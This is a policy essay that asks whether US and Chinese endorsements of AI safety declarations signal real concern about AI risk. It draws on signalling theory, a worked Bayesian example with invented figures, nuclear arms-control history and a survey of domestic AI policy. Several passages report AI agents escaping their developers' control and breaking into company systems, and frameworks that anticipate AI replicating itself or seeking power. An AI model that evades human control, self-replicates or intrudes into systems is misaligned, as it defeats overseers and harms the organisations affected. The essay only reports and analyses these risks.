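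Governments have both honest and strategic reasons to express worry about AI. A government that fears an accident spreading across borders wants its rival to understand the danger, because a careless rival may cause the accident. But a government that only wants its rival to slow down also has a reason to sound worried, and nobody can tell the two apart from their words alone.

What governments say can still be worth listening to. Although there is always an equilibrium in which listeners ignore everything and speakers therefore babble, Farrell and Rabin call it absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to lie. They think people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" This is a sensible way to read a summit declaration.

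### Costly signals

A *costly signal* is an act that a government would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains why states need such signals. In his model, one state decides how much to seize from another without knowing whether the other will fight. The threatened state can first announce which interests it would go to war over. If it loses nothing by making the announcement, the announcement generally doesn't change how much the first state seizes. A state with no intention of fighting would make whichever announcement led to the smallest seizure, so the first state learns nothing from it.

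Sincere governments can also struggle to be believed. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. He meant it, but such warnings had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", because he knew Russia would talk this way whether or not it intended to fight. A government that truly feared AI might have the same trouble convincing a rival that suspected it of wanting an advantage.

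A signal shows commitment only if it requires a sacrifice that a less committed government might refuse to make. Hosting a lavish summit is expensive, but a government that only wanted prestige would also pay for one. Fearon lists five ways states commonly show they are willing to fight: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops abroad, and making promises that would damage them politically at home if broken.

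Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) divides costly signals into two types. A leader can *sink costs* by paying up front, as with mobilisation, or *tie hands* by ensuring political damage at home if they don't follow through. For AI, a government might sink costs by making its own companies delay a profitable model, and tie its hands by promising voters that it would stop a dangerous one. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type of signal. But Branislav Slantchev, another political scientist, argued that mobilisation both costs money and changes the chances of victory, and found that bluffing can then occur.

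There is some evidence that politicians respond to these signals as the theory predicts. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that both types of signal affected how determined they thought another country was.

A public statement can constrain a leader's later choices, even though making it is free. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, models a crisis in four steps: a challenger threatens, a defender decides whether to mobilise, the challenger presses on or backs off, and the defender fights or gives way. Leaders who back down after a public show of force suffer "audience costs", or punishment by people at home. Determined defenders are more willing to mobilise because they don't expect to back down. The challenger can therefore treat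 mobilisation as evidence, though not proof, that the defender will fight.

Summit declarations on AI create very little of this pressure. Few voters have heard of them, and the wording is usually so loose that nobody could prove a government had broken its word. The pressure also works only on leaders who have something to fear from an audience. Fearon notes that a perfectly secure leadership would have to signal its intentions by staking its international reputation, spending money or taking military risks. Xi does not face competitive elections, so a public promise probably constrains him less than it would an American president, whatever he privately thinks about AI.

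Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the same reasoning to joining an international body. In her model, a reliable state keeps its promises after joining and an unreliable one breaks them. If joining requires nothing, both types join, and the existing members can't tell which type they have admitted. Moderate entry requirements keep the unreliable state out, but very demanding ones keep everybody out.

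When joining a group requires no sacrifice, an existing member should cooperate with a newcomer only if the chance that the newcomer is reliable is greater than *d*/(*b* + *d*), where *b* is what the member gains if cooperation succeeds and *d* is what it loses if the newcomer lets it down. If the potential loss is three times the potential gain, that chance must be more than 75%. Governments gave up almost nothing by signing the Bletchley or New Delhi declaration.

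Even a binding promise with real consequences is imperfect evidence. According to research that Martin cites, members of military alliances break their commitments in wartime about 25% of the time.

### Reasons to sign without believing

Status is probably the most common motive for signing. A government that endorses a text alongside the great powers looks like one of them, almost regardless of the text's content. After Trump, Xi and Putin issued their joint declaration in Shenzhen in November 2026, Jonathan Eyal of RUSI told Reuters that Putin had "gained credibility and escape from pariah status". Putin would have gained about as much from a joint declaration on an unrelated subject.

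Another motive for signing is to be included in later discussions. Countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration could expect invitations to later meetings and some influence over the scientific report. A government that thinks loss of control is nonsense may be especially keen to take part, since other governments might otherwise adopt rules based on the idea.

Governments also dislike being among the few that refuse to sign. In Paris, journalists wanted to know why the United States and Britain had refused, but hardly anyone asked the roughly 60 other governments why they had agreed. Governments face the same pressure when more than 120 countries have already co-sponsored a UN resolution. For a small country with no frontier AI companies, signing has no drawbacks, while refusing means having to explain itself to the host.

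Finally, new texts often reuse the wording of earlier ones, as apparently happened with the two UN resolutions of 2024. A government that expects international rules eventually will therefore want to influence the wording early, which is easier as a participant than as a critic.

A government with these motives still reveals something when it signs. Fearon points to economic research showing that cheap talk can credibly signal a willingness to negotiate seriously. China's endorsement at Bletchley may therefore be better evidence that Beijing wanted to discuss AI with the West than that it feared AI.

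### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. An observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain government takes loss of control seriously. If it does, there is a 95% chance that it would sign a summit declaration. If it doesn't, there is still an 80% chance that it would sign, for reasons like those given above.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such governments, 300 take the danger seriously and 700 don't. If 285 of the serious governments and 560 of the others sign, about 34% of the 845 signatories are serious. Seeing a government sign therefore raises an observer's estimate of the probability that it is serious from 30% to about 34%.

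Suppose a serious government would perform some other act with probability 0.5 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.1. Then 150 of the 300 serious governments and 70 of the 700 unconcerned ones would act, so about 68% of the governments that act (150 of 220) would be serious. The act is much stronger evidence of seriousness than the signature, even though half of the serious governments don't perform it.

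| What the observer sees | Probability if the government is serious | Probability if it is not | Estimate moves from 30% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| It signs | 0.95 | 0.80 | 34% |
| It refuses to sign | 0.05 | 0.20 | 10% |
| It performs the costly act | 0.50 | 0.10 | 68% |
| It does not perform the costly act | 0.50 | 0.90 | 19% |

The estimate depends heavily on the figure of 0.80. If an unconcerned government would sign only half the time, a signature would raise the estimate to 45%. The Seoul ministerial statement describes dangerous models in detail, which should put off more of the governments that think the subject silly, so endorsing it is better evidence of concern than endorsing a vaguer text.

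The United States and China have both endorsed six of the main texts, but the six signatures aren't independent evidence of what either government believes, because a government that signs once for the sake of status will probably sign again for the same reason. With the original figures, six independent signatures would raise the observer's estimate from 30% to about 55%, so the actual signatures should raise it by less. Most of the six texts also don't mention loss of control, so endorsing those texts is no evidence of a view on it.

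Refusals are harder to interpret than the table suggests. On these figures, a refusal lowers the estimate to about 10%, yet Britain said it refused to sign in Paris partly because the text did not deal adequately with national security. The calculation assumes that serious governments are more likely to sign, but the opposite may be true when the text is weak. If a serious government would refuse a weak text with probability 0.30 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.20, a refusal raises the estimate from 30% to 39%, and a signature lowers it to 27%. An observer therefore has to read the text, and preferably the government's explanation, before deciding whether a refusal raises or lowers the estimate.

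The absence of a visible sacrifice can also mislead observers about what a government believes. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* shows that a strong state may deliberately look weak in a crisis, giving up the chance of a better deal to keep the advantage of surprise if war breaks out. A government worried about AI might similarly keep its precautions secret, for instance because announcing them would reveal what its most advanced models can do.

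### The case for declarations

Declarations can be useful even if they reveal nothing about what the signatories believe. Once a leader has endorsed a sentence, critics at home and abroad can quote it back, as China's ambassador did to the United States on the day the UN adopted the Chinese resolution. This gives a government some reason to avoid the behaviour it has condemned, particularly if it will be negotiating with the same countries for years. But critics need definite wording to quote, because they would find it hard to embarrass a government for failing to act "as appropriate".

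A declaration can also lead to further meetings and work. The governments at Bletchley promised to meet again, and agreed the next day to support a scientific report. Writing that report required money, a secretariat and permission to start, but it did not require every government to be worried about AI.

Signing a statement can also give officials cover, though this benefit is the hardest to document. In a ministry focused mainly on economic growth, a civil servant who wants to study loss of control can point out that the country has formally recognised the problem. Cover may matter even more in China, where researchers can more easily discuss a sensitive subject with foreigners once the government has endorsed a text about it. It may have helped the well-connected Chinese experts who set up a body for international discussions after Bletchley, although they could have had other reasons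 for doing so.

Sceptics reasonably reply that governments tend to sign commitments to do what they were going to do anyway. Martin describes Jana von Stein's study of an International Monetary Fund rule against certain currency restrictions. Countries that accepted the rule mostly complied with it, but von Stein concluded that this was because those that would have found it difficult had stayed out, and that the legal commitment itself added very little. If that is true of a treaty obligation, it is likely to be true of a declaration that nobody enforces. So a government's good behaviour after signing is not enough to show that signing caused it.

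### "A nuclear war cannot be won"

The best historical test of how much a signature reveals is a sentence that rival governments have endorsed repeatedly for more than 40 years: "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on it in Geneva on 21 November 1985, and also declared that their countries would not seek military superiority.

In the rest of their joint statement, published by the Reagan Library (1985), the two leaders gave officials a lot of work. They agreed to speed up negotiations on nuclear and space weapons, called for early progress on the principle of 50% cuts and on an interim agreement about intermediate-range missiles, and said that their negotiators would agree ways of verifying compliance. Experts were to study setting up centres to reduce nuclear risk, and foreign ministers would meet regularly. Some of the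 firmest instructions concerned student exchanges and sport, where the leaders told their agencies to draw up programmes, which they would review at their next meeting.

In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create nuclear risk reduction centres, and that December they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. *Statement by five nuclear-armed states* (2022), by the British anti-nuclear group Christian CND, credits the Geneva summit with leading to the treaty.

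That gives the sentence too much credit, and perhaps the summit too. The arms negotiations had begun before the leaders met, based on an agreement from January 1985. Gorbachev later made large concessions, including letting American inspectors visit Soviet missile sites. James Walsh, another political scientist whose work Martin describes, argues that Gorbachev was sending costly signals to the United States. The summit probably helped by giving both sides a programme of work and a promise to meet again, but by 1987 Washington had much better evidence of Soviet intentions than anything in the Geneva text.

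Biden and Putin repeated the sentence in June 2021, also in Geneva, according to a timeline by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States endorsed it together for the first time. The Russian foreign ministry said Russia had initiated the joint statement, according to the PIR Center, a Russian think tank.

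The five governments had planned to present the statement around a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but the pandemic delayed the conference. According to Inter Press Service's *On Nuclear Weapons, Actions Belie Reassuring Words* (2022), the statement was partly meant to create a positive atmosphere there. The nuclear powers could expect complaints at the conference about slow disarmament, so they had a diplomatic reason to sign even if they intended to change nothing.

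Many arms control experts were pleased anyway. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, found it encouraging that the five had negotiated a text at a time of high tension, but said they would need to change their tone and seek compromise. Former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*, called the text "an important foundation" for reducing nuclear risk and added that leaders now had to instruct their governments. The defence of AI declarations is similar, in that it treats a statement as a start, provided that someone is then assigned to act on it.

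Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. On 27 February, eight weeks after the statement, Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto a "special regime of combat duty" (Bugos, *Putin Orders Russian Nuclear Weapons on Higher Alert*, 2022). According to The Moscow Times' *Key Questions After Putin's Nuclear Announcement* (2022), none of the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's published doctrine applied. The analyst Marc Finaud said the threat showed "the ambiguity, perhaps even hypocrisy, of this type of declaration".

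The five governments' statement that nobody can win a nuclear war may be better described as ambiguous. Putin could have sincerely believed it and still made nuclear threats, because a leader who thinks everyone is terrified of nuclear war has a good reason to threaten one. The statement describes a shared danger but doesn't commit the governments to keep their forces at normal alert or stop making threats. A government could likewise believe everything the Bletchley Declaration says about catastrophic AI risk and still race to build the most powerful model.

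The statement did give Russia's critics something to quote. In August 2022, in a paper published by the UK government, Britain, France and the United States called on Russia to recommit "in words and deeds" to the principles it had endorsed in January. Defenders of declarations have exactly this use in mind, but the appeal had no visible effect. The NPT conference ended that month without a consensus document. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Outcome Highlights Deficit in Disarmament Diplomacy, Divisions Between Nuclear Rivals* (2022), Russia objected to language about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russia had seized in March.

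The comparison with AI is imperfect because hardly anyone doubts that nuclear war would be a disaster. An observer in 1985 or 2022 would already have been almost certain that the leaders believed "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", so their signatures could reveal little about their beliefs. The nuclear statement is a better test of whether declarations change what governments do. Outsiders don't know what the US and Chinese governments believe about loss of control of AI, so a signature on an AI statement could tell them more, if the wording were strong enough that a sceptical government would refuse to sign.

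Trump, Xi and Putin used the sentence again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. It appears in the last of four points in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), after passages on UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The International Criminal Court has sought Putin's arrest since 2023, so the immunity passage gave him a reason to sign that was unrelated to nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI, although Trump and Xi had discussed it that day.

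The three leaders gave their officials no work beyond a dialogue on nuclear risks, for which they set no date. They announced no arms control talks and did not ask experts to study anything. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said the three countries would stay in contact at working level, so more could follow. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence but said, "We need much more than rhetoric." When Reagan and Gorbachev used the same words in 1985, they also gave their officials several pages of work.

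## Whether the two governments' own documents and actions match what they signed

Governments write summit texts partly to impress foreigners, but they have less reason to do so when they instruct their own officials, and they usually have to give something up when they restrict their own companies. Judged by what they have written and done at home, the United States and China hold similar views on AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons, but their public positions on loss of control have diverged. Both have done the most about the danger of falling behind the other, which none of the joint texts mentions.

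### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. In English-language AI policy, "safety" usually means preventing a system from causing harm by accident or through its own behaviour, and "security" means protection against hostile people. Chinese officials use *anquan* for both, and it also appears in their terms for national security and "content security", which includes keeping banned political material off the internet.

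Translators therefore have to choose between "safe" and "secure". In an editor's note to *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum of specialists, DigiChina writes that the first word of Xi's phrase for what AI should be could be translated either way, and that it chose "secure" when it translated the same phrase in 2018. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, avoids the choice by printing "Safety/Security" in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

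The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who wants better AI *anquan* may be thinking of a model that resists being shut down, a stolen database or a chatbot that will discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. Anyone who counts mentions of "AI safety" in translated Chinese documents will overestimate how much of the interest is in models that resist being shut down. A literal translation into Chinese could also hide the change in priorities that Britain meant to show when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

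The word "control" raises a similar problem. In the same April 2025 speech, Xi called for AI to be "controllable" and for chips and software to be "autonomously controllable", meaning free of dependence on foreign suppliers. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's CISS in Beijing, reported that Chinese writers had no established definition of loss of control for AI. It described the term as meaning either that a system stops working as the rules or its users intend, or that people lose the ability to manage it. An ordinary malfunction would fit the first meaning, so the Chinese term is about as loose as "issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration.

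### American documents under two presidents

In his national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden told the American AI Safety Institute to test, with developers' consent, whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on chemical or biological weapons, behave maliciously without human direction, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. His officials had turned the loose language of Bletchley and Seoul into measurable abilities. Most of the memorandum, however, was about adopting AI quickly in defence and intelligence work and staying ahead of rivals. Biden left office three months later, so the memorandum is now mainly evidence of what one administration believed.

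Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, but it still says the most powerful models are likely to create new national security risks, and it names cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It calls for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. It also acknowledges, much as governments had at Bletchley, that developers poorly understand how frontier models work, and it proposes research into controlling them. Its stated concern is that the armed forces cannot rely on an unpredictable system, and it does not describe a system escaping.

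In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, the US intelligence agencies treated AI largely as a contest. They judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030.

Trump has since dismissed the dangers much more bluntly. In September 2026 he told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Later that month, on 26 September, the day after the White House announced its AI dialogue with China, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He compared warnings about AI with other "hoaxes", such as global warming. Asked about working with China, he answered, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). Three days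 later he said that governing AI jointly with Xi would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that Trump had also announced a voluntary accord, signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies, to address concerns about AI. In June he had signed an order on testing frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the dangers are a hoax.

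### Chinese documents

Xi made his fullest published remarks to senior officials on AI risk on 25 April 2025, when he chaired a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group of about two dozen people. The summary by Xinhua, the state news agency, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), devotes one of its six paragraphs on his speech to risk. In it, he says AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and calls for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In the other paragraphs, he calls for China to "win superiority" in AI, master high-end chips and spread AI through industry.

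The specialists in DigiChina's forum disagreed about how significant this was. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed since 2018. Xi had not mentioned language models or artificial general intelligence, and the professor invited to lecture the Politburo came from an older branch of the field. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI thought a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in such a document, but pointed out that Xi named no particular risk. The word "unprecedented" could describe mass unemployment or fake news as well as a system nobody can stop.

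The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet and AI, has overseen far more specific papers. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, says it cannot rule out future AI gaining resources by itself, replicating itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, calls this the first explicit Chinese scenario of its kind. Four months before the Framework, China had not endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement, which describes models that replicate without human approval. The Framework is more dramatic than that statement, which supports the view that Beijing objected mainly to the format of the Seoul meeting.

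The second version, published in September 2025, added the risk that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence and then seek power, and it made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. It also lists the risk that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The recommended remedies include leaving sensitive weapons data out of training, having humans make the final decision at critical stages, and building "circuit breakers" into systems for extreme situations (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*).

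The Framework is non-binding guidance. It also covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer say it is unclear how the Party ranks them.

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in Shanghai in July 2025, includes detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* found their implementation unclear. The plan is also weaker evidence than the Framework because China addressed it to other governments.

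China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, refers to mechanisms like those Xi requested for AI two months later, according to Wagner and Zhou. Most of the plan deals with older problems. Chinascope, a website that summarises Chinese documents, lists natural disasters, accidents, epidemics, terrorism, financial crises and mass protests among the events it covers. In September 2025 the standards committee behind the Framework issued separate guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI services. The guidelines cover ten types of incident, including some that internet regulators dealt with before chatbots were available. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists banned content, data leaks and cyberattacks among them.

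China still had no general AI law in August 2026, when Sun Xiaobo, a foreign ministry official, told a UN meeting that the country was accelerating research into one. According to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026), the draft five-year plan of March 2026 calls for more use of AI in "security governance", including early warning, command and rapid response, a passage that treats AI as a tool for keeping order.

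The CAC and other agencies went further in May 2026 with joint guidelines on AI agents. The regulators told developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour. They listed "operational loss of control" among the risks and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July, Xi attended China's main AI conference for the first time and said that AI should "always remain under human control".

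### The institutes and their names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institutes worked closely together, and in late 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. They depended on the companies' cooperation because neither institute could require a company to submit a model or stop it from releasing one.

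When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, the government said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. Two months later, it published a set of tests for whether AI agents could replicate themselves, one of the dangers ministers had described in Seoul.

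The American change was greater. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The department told the centre to continue testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to assess foreign AI systems as well. That September the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found weaker than American models, easier to hijack and more likely to repeat Chinese government positions. Some of this is useful safety research, but it also reads like an argument for buying American AI.

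China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which well-connected Chinese experts set up in February 2025. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, and has no power over companies. At the Shanghai conference in July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its future is uncertain, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new international organisation proposed by China would replace it as the country's main body for AI safety governance. If so, Beijing valued the association at least partly as a way to represent China abroad.

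### Testing before release

China has required checks on chatbots since August 2023. Companies must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. A national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It builds on a technical document that lists 31 risks to check for, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values".

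Other Chinese tests also focus mostly on familiar faults. In July 2026 the government was building a safety benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a Chinese report on agents that mainly covers leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures. The report also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways to intervene, which Concordia AI reads as a sign of some concern about human control.

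The American approach is voluntary and focuses on hacking. In his order of 2 June 2026, Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, describes the order as a sharp change of direction. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gave officials no power to approve or block a model, and early access would go to agencies working on national security.

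The White House finished the testing framework in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The agents had escaped their developers' control, and the government responded by testing how well models can hack. Such tests are reasonable because an escaped agent that cannot hack is far less dangerous, but they do not measure how likely a model is to escape. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published the framework, so outsiders could not check what else it covers.

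The Chinese government can therefore block a chatbot's public release, but does so mainly because of what it might say. The American government tests models for a danger that both countries acknowledged at Bletchley, but cannot stop the release of a model that fails. Neither government has publicly required a developer to show that a model cannot evade human control.

### The chip rule of 16 November 2026

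Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". Chinese companies had been getting round earlier restrictions by renting chips in other countries' data centres. Under the new rule, a data centre anywhere needs an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to a company headquartered in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which the department thought were being used, or could be used, to pass chips on to China.

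The department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release (The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026)). The Treasury also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so it was preparing to discuss shared risks with Chinese officials while limiting Chinese companies' computing power.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called this "typical economic coercion" that went against the two countries' common understandings (Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026)). The meeting still took place.

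The rule costs American chipmakers sales, which suggests the government is serious about its aim, and that aim is most likely to stay ahead. A supporter could call the rule a safety measure, because keeping chips out of Chinese hands lowers the risk if advanced AI is dangerous and China cannot be trusted with it. But that argument applies only to a government that is also careful with its own companies, and Trump had said in September that he would not slow them down.

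Even that wish has limits. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) mentions divisions within the administration over selling advanced chips abroad. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The administration would probably not have accepted a share of the sales if it considered Chinese AI an intolerable danger. The new rule also exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, and it formally repeals a wider Biden-era licensing system that the department had already decided not to enforce.

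### Is Beijing's concern real?

China's handling of its own Framework is the best evidence that its concern about AI risk is real. Sheehan and Singer point out that the Framework's publishers released the 2025 version during a domestic cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. China used the UN meetings to promote a vaguer plan for spreading AI. The Framework has also led to further work that officials would not need to do if they only wanted to look responsible abroad. Four months after the first version, the standards committee drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second version, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

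China's language has also become more specific each year and has appeared at higher levels of government, from a technical paper in 2024 to Xi's own speeches in 2026. Chinese leaders value control, which gives them their own reasons to dislike a machine they cannot control. The state-run China Daily quoted law professor Hong Yanqing as saying the new principle was meant to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

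Sceptics reply that the binding rules, which mostly govern content, show what the Party cares about. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI, and that parts of its idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". By the Party's definition of safety, a chatbot trained to conceal a famine would be a success. At a Politburo session on the internet in November 2025, Xi seemed to regard AI more as a help in controlling online discussion than as a threat to that control, according to the American translators' introduction to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025).

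Both versions of China's AI Safety Governance Framework came with an official English translation, and the first was presented as a way to carry out the country's Global AI Governance Initiative.

A major state-affiliated Chinese think tank acknowledged the danger of losing control of very advanced AI, but made it a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The think tank does not speak for Xi, and it seems to have written this before AI agents broke into companies' systems in the summer of 2026. Still, it judged how likely the danger was and gave a reason, which no joint text does. Its view also fits CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable.

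The sceptics are probably right about the order of China's priorities, and wrong if they conclude that the lower ones are just for show. Chinese regulators seem to believe that people could lose control of AI, and they are taking steps against it that require little sacrifice. So far, there is no known case of them delaying an important Chinese model because of this risk.

### The same doubts about Washington

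An observer in Beijing could similarly argue that concern about catastrophic AI was never the United States' main motive. American officials warned about the danger while restricting China's access to chips, and in this view the warnings made the restrictions look respectable. After the change of president, most of the warnings stopped but the restrictions continued.

This criticism is unfair to the Biden administration, which ordered tests of American models and sent officials to Geneva to talk about risk. It is harder to rebut for the Trump administration. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, noted that Trump's position contrasted even with Xi's. It also contrasted with that of some American companies. ABC News reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in September 2026 that they were slowing their AI development.

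Trump has reasons to play down the danger whatever he privately thinks, since alarm could lead to regulation and scare investors. His officials may also be more worried than he is, which would explain the June order. Officials in Washington talk to journalists, so such disagreements are easier to see there than in Beijing. Chinese officials could be having a similar argument without outsiders hearing about it, so Chinese policy may look more consistent than it is.

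### The five dangers compared

| Danger | United States | China | Assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Tests of models' hacking ability under Biden and Trump | Security minister's warning about American models | Close, except on who is to blame |
| Biological misuse | DNA screening and model tests | Removal of weapons data from training | Fairly close on paper |
| Loss of control | Tests ordered by Biden, fears dismissed by Trump | Scenario in both Frameworks, human control in Xi's speeches | Apart in public |
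| Military accidents | Published Pentagon rules on autonomous weapons | General calls for caution | Unknown |
| Falling behind the rival | Chip restrictions, *Winning the Race* | Drive for superiority and self-reliance | Close, but opposed |

The two governments agree that AI can be misused for cyberattacks. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Bessent has said much the same about Chinese models. The headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) continues, "They each see the other as the problem". The state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control also tested Chinese coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, so Chinese experts know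 that some of the risk comes from China's own models. But both countries' intelligence services hack foreign networks, and neither government is likely to want to lose that ability.

The Chinese and American documents are fairly similar on biological weapons, although their remedies apply at different stages. The Chinese approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, while the American plan is to stop a would-be attacker from buying the DNA. The similarity may be weaker among China's top leaders. China's official white paper on arms control mentioned the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but not AI's possible role in biological weapons, according to Concordia AI. It is unknown how much either country's leaders worry about a biological attack aided by AI.

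The two governments have roughly swapped positions on loss of control. In October 2024 the American president was ordering tests for autonomous malicious behaviour, while China's only comparable document was a new, non-binding technical paper. By September 2026 Xi was telling the American president that AI must stay under human control, and Trump was comparing such fears to hoaxes. Their actual estimates could be closer than this suggests, though nobody outside the two governments can tell. If Xi shares the think tank's opinion that the danger is real but unlikely soon, and Trump thinks it remote, both would consider it unlikely in the next few years and differ mainly in how they talk about it.

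The two governments can't be compared on military accidents because China's armed forces publish much less than the Pentagon. Since 2012 the Pentagon has had a public directive on autonomous weapons, which requires room for human judgement over the use of force and testing to prevent unintended attacks. In September 2026 Sun Lei, a Chinese diplomat at the UN, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, but he was addressing other governments, so his remarks are not evidence of what Chinese commanders are told.

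Each government regards falling behind the other in AI as a serious danger. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina's forum that Chinese leaders probably saw falling behind as "an existential threat". This shared fear divides the two countries, because no agreement could put both of them ahead. It also affects how each side responds to warnings. When Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's slowdown, he mentioned the danger that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal a "Cold War" tactic.
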